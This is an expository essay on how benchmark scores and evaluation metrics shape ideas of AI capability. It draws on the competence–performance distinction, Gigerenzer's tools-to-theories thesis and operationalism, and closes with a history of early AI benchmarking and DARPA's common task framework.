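# How evaluation metrics shape conceptions of AI competence

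## What are evaluation metrics, and what is competence?

An evaluation metric is a rule that turns the outputs of an artificial intelligence (AI) system on a set of tasks into a number. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a metric attached, which researchers use to compare systems. Developers and researchers get much of their knowledge of AI systems from such numbers. They may learn, for example, that a model answers 80 percent of the questions in a mathematics test, or that it beats its predecessor at programming. They treat these results as evidence of competence, which is what a system can do rather than what it did on one occasion. People in the AI field usually call competence "capability".

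Producing a score takes a series of decisions, such as what counts as a right answer, and each rests on an assumption about what competence is. Over time, people may come to think of an ability in terms of the score, and a tool for measuring competence may end up defining it. Judging whether this happens requires knowing what goes into a score and what competence might be apart from any score.

### The parts of a score

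Suppose a developer gives a translation system ten French sentences to translate into English. One of them is "Il pleut des cordes", literally "it is raining ropes". A professional translator has written "It is raining heavily" as the reference answer, and the system produces "It is pouring". This gets no marks if the wording must match the reference, but full marks from a bilingual judge who marks for meaning. Over the ten sentences, the system matches the reference wording three times and keeps the meaning eight times, so the same output scores 30 percent by the first method and 80 percent by the second.

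The scoring rule is only one of the choices involved in an evaluation. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) divides evaluations into the task, the system and its operating context, the inputs and prompts, the criteria for a good answer, the metric, and the baselines for comparison. Most of the choices relevant here fit under five headings: tasks, conditions, scoring rule, averaging and comparison.

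The tasks are a sample. If all ten sentences come from weather reports, the result is a poor guide to how the system handles contracts. (How far a score supports claims about a wider ability is the subject of construct validity, a theory from psychological testing that *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies to machine learning.)

The conditions are everything about how the system runs. The same model may be given only an instruction to translate, or three worked examples as well; it may have a dictionary to consult, or time to draft and revise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, warns that scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the amount of computation the model may use, and the scaffold (the software that feeds the model its inputs and runs its tools). These settings, it adds, often differ from those in which people use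 the products. A further question is whether the score describes the model alone or the model together with its scaffold. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), give a textbook definition of an AI agent that counts the surrounding software as half of the agent. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, define the model more narrowly as the mathematical function that its parameters compute and treat the rest as background, though they admit that this choice is largely a convention.

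The scoring rule assigns a mark to a single answer. Carro and colleagues warn that practitioners sometimes confuse the criterion, such as faithfulness to the original, with the formula used as a proxy for it, and then can no longer ask whether the formula suits the criterion. Scoring also discards information. Once several systems get nearly everything right on a benchmark, the score hardly distinguishes them, yet *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that the full transcripts of such runs still contain signs of how capable the systems are. In some domains, these signs appeared in the models' reasoning and tool use but not in their messages.

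Then the ten marks have to become one number, usually by plain averaging. This looks innocent. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that it commits the evaluator to classical test theory, a model from early twentieth-century psychology that treats an observed mark φ as a true score θ plus an error ε:

φ = θ + ε

The error averages zero and has no correlation with the true score. On this model every sentence is as informative about ability as every other, and the slips cancel out in the long run. Jo and Wilson think the assumption tolerable for people and wrong for current AI systems, whose errors shift systematically with matters that have nothing to do with the ability. Their more realistic version, for question *i*, is

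φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

where s(xᵢ) is the effect of how the question is phrased, r(h) that of settings such as the randomness with which the model picks its words, and g(c) that of the surrounding context, for example instructions that the developer has placed before the user's text. If the translation system does worse whenever the instruction comes in capital letters, another thousand sentences under the same instruction will not average the damage away.

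The last element is a comparison, because a score of 80 percent means little without one. Suppose a rival system matches the reference wording on five of the ten sentences and keeps the meaning on six. It beats the first system on exact wording, 50 percent to 30, but loses on meaning, 60 percent to 80. A comparison with people also depends on who they are, such as professionals with an hour to spare or students without a dictionary, and on whether they are scored by the same rule. Two good translators may well word a sentence differently, in which case the exact-wording rule marks at least one of them wrong. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, argue that accurate claims about algorithms require rigorous testing of humans too. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* criticises researchers for examining the machine's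 performance sceptically but hardly examining how they chose and scored its human equivalent, so that the machine is compared with an inflated idea of human competence.

### Competence and performance

The distinction between competence and performance comes from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from the use of that language in concrete situations. Real speech is full of false starts, changes of plan and broken rules. A speaker who loses track of a long sentence because of limited memory or attention still knows the grammar. Chomsky wrote that performance would directly reflect competence only in an ideal speaker, free of such limits, in a completely uniform speech community. Linguists, like children learning to talk, therefore have to infer the rules of a language from imperfect speech.

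Chomsky could discount a slip of the tongue because he had a grammar, a separate account of what the speaker knew. Evaluators of AI systems seldom have a comparable account. According to Jo and Wilson, evaluators treat scores as measurements of capability without specifying what capability means for the benchmark they are using.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines, drawing on research on infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but when psychologists showed them objects floating without support, they stared longer than at objects resting on a surface. They had the knowledge but lacked the motor control to show it. The distinction can also help confirm a difference in competence. Chimpanzees might fail to speak because of their vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee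 called Nim among humans and taught him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Because signing doesn't depend on the vocal tract, his failure made it more reasonable to conclude that the competence was missing.

Firestone calls for "species-fair" comparisons of humans and machines, and finds three ways of making them in earlier experiments. First, researchers can give the machine human limits. Image-recognition networks were notorious for making errors when a picture was changed in ways too faint for people to see. One team passed the pictures through a model of the human retina before the networks processed them. A change that made the networks label a cat a "dog" then had to include visibly doglike features, and people who saw the picture briefly also called it a dog. Second, researchers can give people the machine's limits. Networks had labelled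 patterns of visual noise as "crossword puzzle" or "bagel", which seemed absurd, but people choosing from the same short list of labels agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. Third, researchers can give humans and machines different materials suited to each. Networks did not show a humanlike pattern of recognition on image fragments selected for people, but they did on fragments selected for networks. One difference remained even in a fair comparison. Nine networks learned to tell whether one shape enclosed another, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. This shows that fair tests don't always favour the machine, though these were image networks of the late 2010s and we can't draw conclusions about today's systems from the result.

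Confusing performance with competence leads to two opposite errors, the first of which is inferring competence from success. Harding and Sharadin describe the case of BERT, an early language model that scored highly on tests of whether one statement follows from another. It had largely relied on crude cues, such as how many words the two statements shared, and its performance fell when researchers built examples in which those cues suggested the wrong answer. Memorisation also makes a system look more competent than it is. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) concludes from three experiments that benchmark scores reflect a mix of memorised questions and answers and real generalisation, and likens some evaluations to an exam whose questions the student received beforehand. A translation system that had memorised the reference translations from its training text would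 get full marks under either rule in the example, and the exact-wording rule would favour it over a system that had not seen them.

The other error is to infer incompetence from failure. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) collects cases where language models failed for other reasons. Hu and Frank tested whether models could tell "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". Asking a model which sentence was better often gave worse results than comparing the probabilities it assigned to them, because the question also requires the model to judge grammar explicitly. People had seemed to outperform models on deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions and practice. When Lampinen gave the models a few examples, they did as well as the people or better. Models can also fail because they are allowed too little computation.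 One experimental model got a common-sense puzzle wrong after a few internal steps but right when the researchers allowed it more. And a network can contain a general method for a kind of arithmetic while answers it memorised earlier in training still interfere with its output.

Millière and Rathkopf observe that language model researchers guard against the first error far more often than the second. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) argues that if people's mistakes do not count against their competence, it may be reasonable to discount some of a model's mistakes too. If a model's mistakes do count, then mistakes people make under matched conditions should also count.

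The danger is that a sympathetic evaluator can blame any failure on the conditions. Deciding which failures to excuse requires some idea of what the ability is. For example, models that do well on letter puzzles of the form "ABC becomes ABE, so MNO becomes what?" do worse when the alphabet is scrambled. Lewis and Mitchell took this as a sign that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which the models do badly, and that counting is not part of reasoning by analogy. Even if more testing established how badly the models count, that alone would not settle whether counting is part of the ability.

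The definitions of performance and competence also depend on a standard of success. To avoid talking about what machines "know", Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely behaviour matches that standard on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet it under ideal conditions. If the standard for translation is matching another translator's exact wording, competence becomes the capacity to guess that wording.

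### What it is for a model to have a capability

Harding and Sharadin make the most careful attempt to define a capability without equating it with a benchmark score. They begin with the idea they think most practitioners use, that a model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, it does the task reliably across a range of test items. This definition accounts for failures caused by a bad prompt, but it is too broad. A model told "Whatever I ask, output 57" will give the right answer when asked for the sum of 23 and 34, but nobody would call that addition.

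Their remedy borrows from a long philosophical tradition on human abilities, in which being able to do something means, roughly, succeeding if one tries. On their account, a model is able to do X if and only if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds on the test items where its output is best explained by its being directed at X. They use "trying" as shorthand for output that is best explained this way, and the account does not require the model to have intentions. Their behavioural test for trying is whether the output changes when the evaluator changes something that matters to X, and stays the same when the change is irrelevant to X.

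The prompt about 57 fails the test because the model still answers 57 when 23 is replaced by 24. A second trick prompt, which asks for a random number between 50 and 60, may also yield 57 by luck, but the answer is liable to change when the evaluator writes "plus" instead of the plus sign. In a full evaluation, the evaluator would run many items under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that fail the test, and check whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set. If few outputs are left, the evidence is weak.

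A less artificial model might add correctly only when the prompt tells it to write out its working. With that instruction, it still answers correctly when the numbers change or the question is reworded. On Harding and Sharadin's account, this model can add, and its failures under other prompts are failures of performance. They accept that, when models are compared, each should therefore get the prompt that suits it best, provided that it is really attempting the task under that prompt.

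The verdict is harder to reach if success depends on the exact words of the instruction, so that "show your working" succeeds and "write out your steps" fails. The account lets the evaluator pick any prompt as part of the background. But rewording the instruction doesn't change the sum, so it counts as an irrelevant change, and under the behavioural test the answer should survive irrelevant changes. The account leaves to judgement how much rewording a capability must survive, and by its own admission it can be difficult to tell whether a change is relevant enough.

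They concede other limits. In translation, any change to the input may be relevant, so half of the test can't be applied, and an evaluator might have to look at the model's internal computations. Another difficult case is a model trained so thoroughly against producing hate speech that no prompt would make it do so. Intuitively, the model has lost the ability, yet "if it tried, it would succeed" may still be true of it. Philosophers have amendments for the same problem in human cases.

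*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes alternative definitions of capability that would classify some systems differently. Under one, a model has a capability within a stated domain if its outputs there approximate the right function. Under another, a model has the capability if it contains a circuit that performs the computation, even if that circuit is never active. The network whose memorised answers overrode its arithmetic has the capability under the circuit definition but may lack it under the domain definition.

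### Three claims about influence

That metrics shape conceptions of AI competence can mean three things, and evidence for one of them is easily taken for evidence of another.

A metric can supply evidence for beliefs about a system. People who read that the translation system scored 30 percent will probably think less of it than people who read that it scored 80. Jo and Wilson assert this kind of influence when they write that evaluations "critically shape public and scientific expectations", but they do not measure it. Measuring it would take an experiment or survey that shows different people different scores for the same outputs and records what they believe about the system. A difference between the groups would not show that their idea of translation had changed, because both might still think that a good translation keeps the meaning.

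A stronger claim is that a metric supplies the concept of competence, so that people come to think of translating well as matching a reference. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contends that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were synonymous with capabilities, but it makes this point in its introduction, with a few examples and no count. Some papers explicitly define capability in terms of performance. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, defines capability on a task as the probability of success. It distinguishes "natural", "intrinsic" and "resilience" capabilities according to whether the model receives no help, correct help or false help with the preliminary steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's capability once the chance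 of success passes a threshold, to exclude lucky guesses. However, a definition adopted for one paper is weak evidence of what anyone takes competence to be, and *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) states that its scores reflect observed performance rather than underlying competence.

To show that a metric shaped a concept of competence, one would have to show that the concept came after the metric and took its form from it. Otherwise, researchers may have chosen the metric because it suited what they already believed. Relevant evidence can come from histories of the field and from how people classify new cases, such as whether they regard a faithful paraphrase as a mistake.

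Finally, a metric can change the systems it scores. If developers train the translation system to match reference wordings, it will tend to produce them, whatever people believe about translation. Researchers can test for this effect by training otherwise identical systems under different scoring rules and comparing what they can do. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) uses scores both to define a capability and to change the system. It defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items, then uses the groups on which a model does badly to decide what to train it on next.

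## How can a measuring tool become a theory of the mind?

Whether a concept of competence came from a metric is partly a historical question, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer investigated a similar one about his own field. In the 1950s and 1960s, psychologists began to describe the mind as a statistician that draws samples, tests hypotheses and weighs the consequences of errors. Gigerenzer (1991) argued in *From Tools to Theories* that they took this picture from the statistical methods they used to analyse their experiments.

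Gigerenzer called this route to new ideas the tools-to-theories heuristic. He argued that scientists who use a tool every day find in it metaphors and concepts for new theories, and that their colleagues accept those concepts more readily if they know the tool too. By "tools" he meant anything scientists use to evaluate theories, from clocks to statistical tests. In the cases he studied, researchers started with the method of testing, drew the theory from it, and only then collected the kind of data that the theory required. This reverses the usual account, in which scientists collect data, form a theory and then test it.

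He limited the claim to one group of cognitive theories, though he thought similar things had happened elsewhere. One of his examples, which appears again in Gigerenzer (2024), *Can psychology learn from the natural sciences?*, is the bell-shaped curve that astronomers used to estimate a star's true position from scattered observations. Adolphe Quetelet, who began as an astronomer, applied the curve to society. Quetelet treated the "average man" like the star's true position, and individual people like errors around it. The physicists Boltzmann and Maxwell read Quetelet and reasoned that gas molecules might also be unpredictable individually but regular in large numbers. This led to statistical mechanics, so a theory that starts from a tool can be very successful.

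### Detecting a signal

Psychologists had long used thresholds to explain how loud a tone must be for someone to hear it. On this view, a person hears the tone if its effect on the nervous system exceeds a fixed level, and notices that one weight is heavier than another if the difference in effect is large enough. Edward Titchener thought these just noticeable differences were the elements of the mind, and counted about 44,000 of them.

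In 1954, Tanner and Swets replaced the fixed threshold with a decision. Their model was a method of testing hypotheses devised by the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. The tester begins with two hypotheses, H₀ and H₁, each of which gives a probability to every possible result. When result *x* comes in, the tester works out the likelihood ratio

L(x) = p(x | H₁) / p(x | H₀)

which is how many times more probable the result is under H₁ than under H₀. If the ratio is above a chosen criterion, the tester accepts H₁, and otherwise H₀. Either decision can be wrong, and the tester sets the criterion by considering what each kind of error would cost.

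In signal detection theory, H₀ becomes "there is only noise" and H₁ "there is a signal as well as noise". The result *x* is the effect on the listener's senses, which varies from trial to trial. The brain works out the ratio and compares it with a criterion, and the listener says yes or no. Saying yes to noise is a false alarm, and saying no to a signal is a miss.

Suppose that noise alone produces effects averaging 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and that a faint tone raises the average to 1. A cautious listener says yes whenever the effect is above 0.5, where the ratio is 1, and so hears 69 percent of the tones and gives false alarms on 31 percent of the silent trials. An eager listener says yes to anything above −0.5, where noise is 2.7 times as likely as a tone to have produced the effect. This listener reports 93 percent of the tones but gives false alarms on 69 percent of the silent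 trials. An experimenter who counts only the tones reported will conclude that the eager listener hears better. One who counts all correct answers, with half the trials silent, will rate the cautious listener higher, at 69 percent against 62. According to signal detection theory, the two listeners hear equally well and differ only in how willing they are to say yes.

In *Implications of Psychophysical Data*, Tanner (1961) openly described his general theory as "the general model of testing statistical hypotheses". Four years later he called the observer a "Neyman-Pearson" detector. His unpublished flowcharts included a drawing of a tiny statistician at work in the brain.

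The new theory changed what psychologists studied. They began to ask how to shift a person's criterion, and they recorded false alarms and misses separately, which had not been common before, as far as Gigerenzer could tell. New data had not prompted the theory. Tanner and Swets admitted that it seemed inconsistent with much of the existing data, and they criticised the form of those data. Other researchers later applied the same model to memory, eyewitness testimony and the ability to tell random patterns from non-random ones.

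### Finding a cause

Gigerenzer's other main case concerns how people decide what caused an event. Albert Michotte had shown people moving dots, and they saw one dot push or chase another. He thought they perceived the cause directly, without inference. Jean Piaget had distinguished 17 kinds of causality in children's thinking. In 1967, the social psychologist Harold Kelley proposed that ordinary people find causes the way behavioural scientists do, by analysis of variance.

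The statistician R. A. Fisher developed this method, known as ANOVA, for experiments. A researcher who grows wheat with three fertilisers, on several plots each, can compare how much the yields differ between fertilisers with how much they differ between plots that had the same one:

F = variation between groups / variation within groups

If F is large, chance differences between plots are an unlikely explanation, and the researcher concludes that the choice of fertiliser affects the yield. The method can also test several possible causes at once.

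Suppose Anna cries at a film. According to Kelley, an observer explains this by considering whether other people cry at it, whether Anna cries at other films, and whether she cries every time she sees this one. If everyone cries at this film and Anna cries at no other, the observer attributes her crying to the film. If nobody else cries and Anna cries at every film, the observer attributes it to something about Anna. Without knowing it, the observer has done an analysis of variance with people, films and occasions as the factors.

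Gigerenzer found what he called the "fingerprints" of ANOVA in the research that followed. ANOVA requires repeated observations, so experimenters started telling their subjects how often events happened, information that had played no part in Michotte's or Piaget's work. Researchers concentrated on the one kind of causality that ANOVA detects and lost interest in the others. They also came to treat finding a cause as an inference from data, whereas Michotte had treated it as perception.

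Some of these features of the theory came from how psychologists used the tool, not from its mathematics. Early nineteenth-century astronomers had similar tests, but they trusted their theory and used the tests to throw out suspicious observations. Psychologists trust the observations and use the tests to reject hypotheses. Gigerenzer suggests that if Kelley had lived in the astronomers' time, he would have proposed a different theory, in which people start from their expectations and doubt any evidence that doesn't fit.

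### Ideas that came too early

A theory can resemble a tool by coincidence, so Gigerenzer also looked at the timing. Fisher's and Neyman and Pearson's methods belong to inferential statistics, which draws conclusions from samples. They had been available since the 1920s, but experimental psychologists took little interest in them before 1940. By the early 1950s, half of the psychology departments in leading American universities taught Fisher's methods, and by 1955 more than 80 percent of experimental articles in leading journals used inferential statistics. Gigerenzer takes 1955 as roughly when the tool became standard. Kelley's proposal fits this timing well, since about 70 percent of experimental articles used ANOVA by the time he made it, and psychologists cited his theory more than 900 times in a decade.

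If Gigerenzer is right, psychologists would have ignored or misunderstood statistical theories of the mind before statistics became a standard tool in their field. He knew of two cases that could test this.

Egon Brunswik, a psychologist at Berkeley, studied how people perceive the true size or shape of things from unreliable cues. In the late 1930s he began analysing his experiments with correlations, and in the 1940s he proposed that the perceptual system is an "intuitive statistician" that calculates correlations between cues and objects. His colleagues mostly failed to understand the idea and rejected it. Correlation was the method of a rival camp that studied differences between people, and Ernest Hilgard, dismissing Brunswik's approach in 1955, called correlation "an instrument of the devil". Psychologists accepted the intuitive statistician only later, when it was said to use their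 own statistical methods. Fritz Heider, whom Kelley credited as his inspiration, also drew on the rival camp when he suggested factor analysis, the tool behind many theories of general intelligence, as a model of causal reasoning. Experimental psychologists ignored his suggestion until Kelley replaced factor analysis with ANOVA.

The other case is Louis Thurstone's 1927 model of how people compare two stimuli. It contained the same two overlapping bell curves as signal detection theory and was formally equivalent to it. But neither Thurstone nor his followers added an observer who sets a criterion and weighs the consequences of errors. Reviewing the model fifty years later, Duncan Luce found it hard to believe that Thurstone had shown no awareness of such a small step.

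This is weak evidence for a general thesis, and both cases allow other explanations. Brunswik was early, but he also had the wrong camp's tool, and we can't tell from his case which mattered more. Thurstone's subjects judged which of two things was greater. No trial lacked a signal, so the experimenter didn't have to distinguish false alarms from misses, and Thurstone may have left out the criterion because he had no use for it.

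*How to Explain Behavior?* (Gigerenzer, 2020) adds the case of the computer. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had argued since the late 1950s that thinking works much like a computer program, but most psychologists did not accept this until they began using computers themselves in the 1970s and 1980s. Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies had a computer in the 1960s, but its staff spent more time repairing and debugging it than using it for research. Simon acknowledged in 1979 that psychologists' unfamiliarity with computers had held the idea back. This is useful evidence because Simon advocated the theory and was not defending Gigerenzer's thesis.

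### The cab problem

Habits of using a tool can also enter a theory. Gigerenzer thought this had happened in Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's research on errors of judgement. In one of their best-known problems, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night. In the city, 85 percent of cabs are Green and 15 percent are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue, and a court test shows that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80 percent of the time. How likely is it that the cab was Blue?

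Tversky and Kahneman used Bayes's theorem, which combines the evidence with the probability before the evidence came in:

P(Blue | witness says Blue) = (0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) ≈ 0.41

Tversky and Kahneman's subjects gave a median answer of 0.80. The researchers concluded that people neglect base rates (here, the proportions of cabs in the city).

Gigerenzer replied that statisticians could defend other answers. The proportion of Blue cabs in the city may differ from the chance that a cab in a night-time accident is Blue. Someone who has no reason to suspect one company more than the other can start from 50 percent each, and Bayes's theorem then gives 0.80, the subjects' answer. An analysis in the style of Neyman and Pearson gives anything from 0.28 to 0.82, depending on how much the witness's criterion for saying "Blue" changed between the accident and the court test.

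Gigerenzer blames the way psychologists learned statistics for researchers' treating 0.41 as the only correct answer. Fisher and Neyman disagreed fiercely about what a statistical test shows, but psychology textbooks mixed their ideas and presented the result as the one method of scientific inference. Psychologists got used to the idea that statistics gives a single right answer, and carried that idea into their theories of how people reason.

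The cab problem does have alternative answers, but they do not establish where the assumption came from. The textbooks taught significance tests, while Tversky and Kahneman used Bayes's theorem, so only a general attitude can have passed from the textbooks to their work. Researchers might have picked up that attitude elsewhere, for example from economic theories of rational choice. Kahneman and Tversky also rejected Gigerenzer's portrait of their work, complaining in a 1996 reply that it was so unfaithful that it might mislead readers about the real issues (quoted in Collins, *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*).

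Gigerenzer has experimental evidence for a related point. Psychologists often apply a statistical test without checking its assumptions, and he thought that Kahneman and Tversky had made the same mistake when judging their subjects' answers. They had asked people to judge from personality sketches whether someone was an engineer or a lawyer. The answers hardly changed when the group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers instead of the reverse. But these proportions matter only if the sketches were picked at random, which Kahneman and Tversky mentioned to their subjects in just one word. When Gigerenzer and two colleagues had people draw the sketches blindly from an urn, their answers were closer to what Bayes's theorem requires than to neglect of the base rates. This suggests that the unchecked assumption affected the original result, though again it can't show that the researchers overlooked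 it because of their statistical habits.

### Objections to the thesis

The philosopher David Papineau worried that the thesis would undermine the authority of science. If psychologists believe a theory because their departments began teaching a certain kind of statistics, it is hard to see how they could be following the truth. He allowed that scientists might have to be familiar with a tool before they accept a theory based on it, but they might need good experimental evidence too.

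Gigerenzer and Sturm (2011), in *¿Herramientas=teorías=datos?*, reply that a theory's origin does not settle whether it is true. They are less comfortable with the appeal to experimental evidence, because the evidence may also depend on the tool. An experimenter who believes in signal detection theory designs a study that records hits and false alarms, so the data come in the form that the theory can explain. Because the tool both produced the data and inspired the theory, their agreement is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. Gigerenzer and Sturm don't think this always happens, but they know of no general way to prevent it. They advise scientists to learn the history of their concepts.

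They also concede that most tools never become theories. The weights that nineteenth-century psychologists asked people to lift did not, nor did reaction-time instruments or brain scanners. The thesis doesn't predict which tools will become theories, so it is more useful for explaining cases afterwards.

In *The crowbar model of method and its implications*, the philosopher Thomas Nickles (2019) is more critical of the theorists. He compares a scientific method to a crowbar, which has to fit the world at one end and a human hand at the other. Someone who mistakes the shape of the handle for a fact about the world commits what he calls the crowbar fallacy. Hypothesis testing suits scientists with limited time and data, but this is no reason to think that the brain does it. If a theory is a projection of a method, success with the method will seem to confirm the theory, and Nickles considers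 this viciously circular unless there is independent evidence for the theory. He draws a comparison with biologists who use game theory to describe how animals choose mates. The animals may behave as if they were calculating, but that doesn't show how they actually choose. Nickles is mainly warning about theories that come from tools rather than denying that they do, and Gigerenzer gives much the same warning.

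Signal detection theory also has a more complicated history than Gigerenzer's account suggests. According to Acoustics Today (2015), it grew out of work on radar and sonar at the University of Michigan, where Tanner and others in the Electronic Defense Group studied how people detect weak signals in noise. David Green and Swets, psychology graduate students who also worked in electrical engineering, then brought it to psychologists. So the idea may have come from an engineering problem rather than from the routine analysis of psychological experiments. Tanner and Swets also published a year before Gigerenzer's date for the tool becoming standard, though psychologists were already adopting the tool quickly. This weakens his account of where the theory came from more than his account of why psychologists accepted it.

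Some of the theory is also much older. *Rediscovering the Past*, an article in *Psychological Science*, credits Gustav Fechner, a nineteenth-century founder of experimental psychology, with the first theory that applied the bell curve of errors to how people tell stimuli apart. According to the article, his theory then vanished, and signal detection theory revived such ideas by adding response bias, the listener's willingness to say yes. If so, the break with the past was smaller than Gigerenzer described. But response bias is also the part of the theory that most resembles Neyman and Pearson's criterion, which supports Gigerenzer's claim about what psychologists borrowed.

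### Operationalism

The physicist Percy Bridgman held a more radical view, called operationalism. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), he argued that a concept means nothing more than the operations we use to measure it. Length, for example, is what we find by laying a ruler end to end. The psychologist Edwin Boring had already defined intelligence in a similar way in 1923, as what the intelligence tests test. He meant this as a starting point that later research might extend, though people often quote it as his final definition.

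The standard objection to operationalism is that it gives us too many concepts. We can't lay rulers to the moon, so we measure its distance with light, and on Bridgman's view this is strictly a different concept of length. He accepted this and thought we could keep one word for convenience where the results agree. The conclusion is harder to accept for intelligence, because each test would then measure its own kind of intelligence, and revising a test would create another kind. No one could say that a test measures intelligence badly. An operationalist can reply that scientists drop some operations because others lead to better laws. But people who replace a faulty thermometer usually think they are measuring the same temperature more accurately, and operationalism makes this hard to say.

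Unlike operationalism, which is a claim about what a concept means, Gigerenzer's thesis is about where a concept came from. A strict operationalist also need not assume that anything underlies a score, whereas Tanner and Swets proposed a process in the brain. In the translation example, an operationalist would say that translating well is just matching the reference. Someone who supposed that good translators search their memory for a reference sentence would have turned the scoring rule into a theory of the translator's mind.

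### Three tests for a borrowed concept

Gigerenzer's evidence suggests three tests for any claim that a concept came from a tool, though he does not list them himself. One is whether the concept appeared, or at least became popular, after people had begun using the tool routinely. Otherwise, the concept may have guided the choice of tool.

A concept is more likely to have come from a measuring tool if it has features of the tool that its subject doesn't require. A shared use of probability isn't enough, since many theories involve probability. A theory that weighs two kinds of error separately is better evidence, and so is a theory of causes that needs repeated observations. Habits in how people use the tool are better evidence still when they reappear in the theory, because mathematics alone can't explain them.

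The remaining test is whether someone proposed much the same idea before the tool was familiar and was ignored or misunderstood. Such a case helps rule out the possibility that the idea caught on only because someone had finally thought of it. This test is the hardest to apply, because people ignore ideas for many reasons and a historian may find only one or two cases.

Kelley's theory does well on timing and on borrowed features, and Heider's neglected suggestion gives it some support on the last test. Signal detection theory has the clearest borrowed features but a less certain origin. A concept could pass all three tests and still be correct, because the tests concern only its history.

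Gigerenzer developed his argument for theories of the human mind, so applying these tests to ideas about AI competence extends it. Nickles has already applied the heuristic outside psychology, to physicists who regard the universe as a computer and biologists who regard life as information processing. For machine translation, one would need to know when scoring against reference translations became routine and whether researchers described good translation differently before then. One would also look for signs that researchers regard a faithful paraphrase as a mistake even when they aren't scoring translations, and that their colleagues ignored earlier proposals of the same idea.

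AI adds a difficulty absent from Gigerenzer's cases. Kelley could not rebuild his subjects to reason by analysis of variance, but developers can train a system on the same measure they use to judge it. (People may also change in response to how others classify them, which the philosopher Ian Hacking called a looping effect.) A concept taken from a metric may therefore come to describe the systems accurately because developers built them to fit it.

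## How did test scores become the standard of competence in AI?

Until the late 1980s, people usually judged an AI system by watching a demonstration. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 26 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. The older ones remembered a small field where everybody knew everybody. A group would show its program handling a toy problem, and colleagues would decide whether they were impressed. One researcher described the performance metric of the time as "Oh my God it does that? No machine ever did that before."

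*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces the history of AI research through 45 interviews, archives and a large database of papers. The interviewees were recalling events from decades earlier, but the written record supports their accounts. For about thirty years the main American funder, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), gave a few elite laboratories millions of dollars with few conditions. Its programme managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work, and the researchers had an understanding not to embarrass one another. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, managers therefore watched the speakers for nervousness and the audience for signs of interest.

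Demonstrations also couldn't settle the field's main disagreements. John McCarthy thought intelligence was logical reasoning, Marvin Minsky thought it would come from many simple modules working together, and Frank Rosenblatt built networks loosely modelled on the brain. Each could demonstrate his approach on a problem that suited it.

### Highleyman's characters

Handwriting researchers had a common test much earlier. Around 1960, several American laboratories were writing programs to read letters and digits, and each reported results on its own samples. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes how Highleyman and Kamentsky of Bell Labs asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits. They put the 1,800 characters on punch cards and tested other groups' methods on them. One method got 19.6 percent accuracy, although its inventors had reported 78.4 percent.

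Highleyman offered to mail the cards to anyone who paid for copying and shipping. He called them a "temporary standard" and said a proper one would need more thought and data. Bledsoe, one of the people who used them, developed his program on characters written by 40 people and tested it on those written by the other ten. This was probably the first recorded test on held-out data, meaning data not used in training.

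A program that has memorised its training characters will do badly on new writers, so a good score on data held back from training is evidence of a more general ability. But Bledsoe's ten writers came from the same group of 50, and their characters went through the same scanner. His test could show only that a program coped with new cases of the same kind, which is less than most people mean by being able to read handwriting.

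### The common task framework

Most of AI carried on without such tests until its funders lost patience. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, published a letter accusing speech recognition researchers of attracting money by "deceit" and "glamor", and funding for the subject nearly disappeared. In the 1980s the rest of AI got into similar trouble. Companies had sold expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists, for problems the systems couldn't handle, such as medical diagnosis.

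In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager, proposed to award a small speech recognition budget by competition. Every team would work on the same task and receive a score on recordings it had not heard. The most accurate team would win the grant, and every team would have to explain its methods. This arrangement became known as the common task framework. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body, ran the evaluations as a neutral party.

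Funders liked test scores because they could see what their money had bought without understanding the systems or trusting the people who built them. They could also show the figures to sceptical colleagues. *State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025) compares these funders with the US Army Corps of Engineers, which, according to the historian Theodore Porter, took up cost-benefit analysis when outsiders began to question its judgement. In both cases, distrust led people to adopt numbers. DARPA needed only a way to tell whether one program transcribed speech better than another, not a theory of what it is to understand speech.

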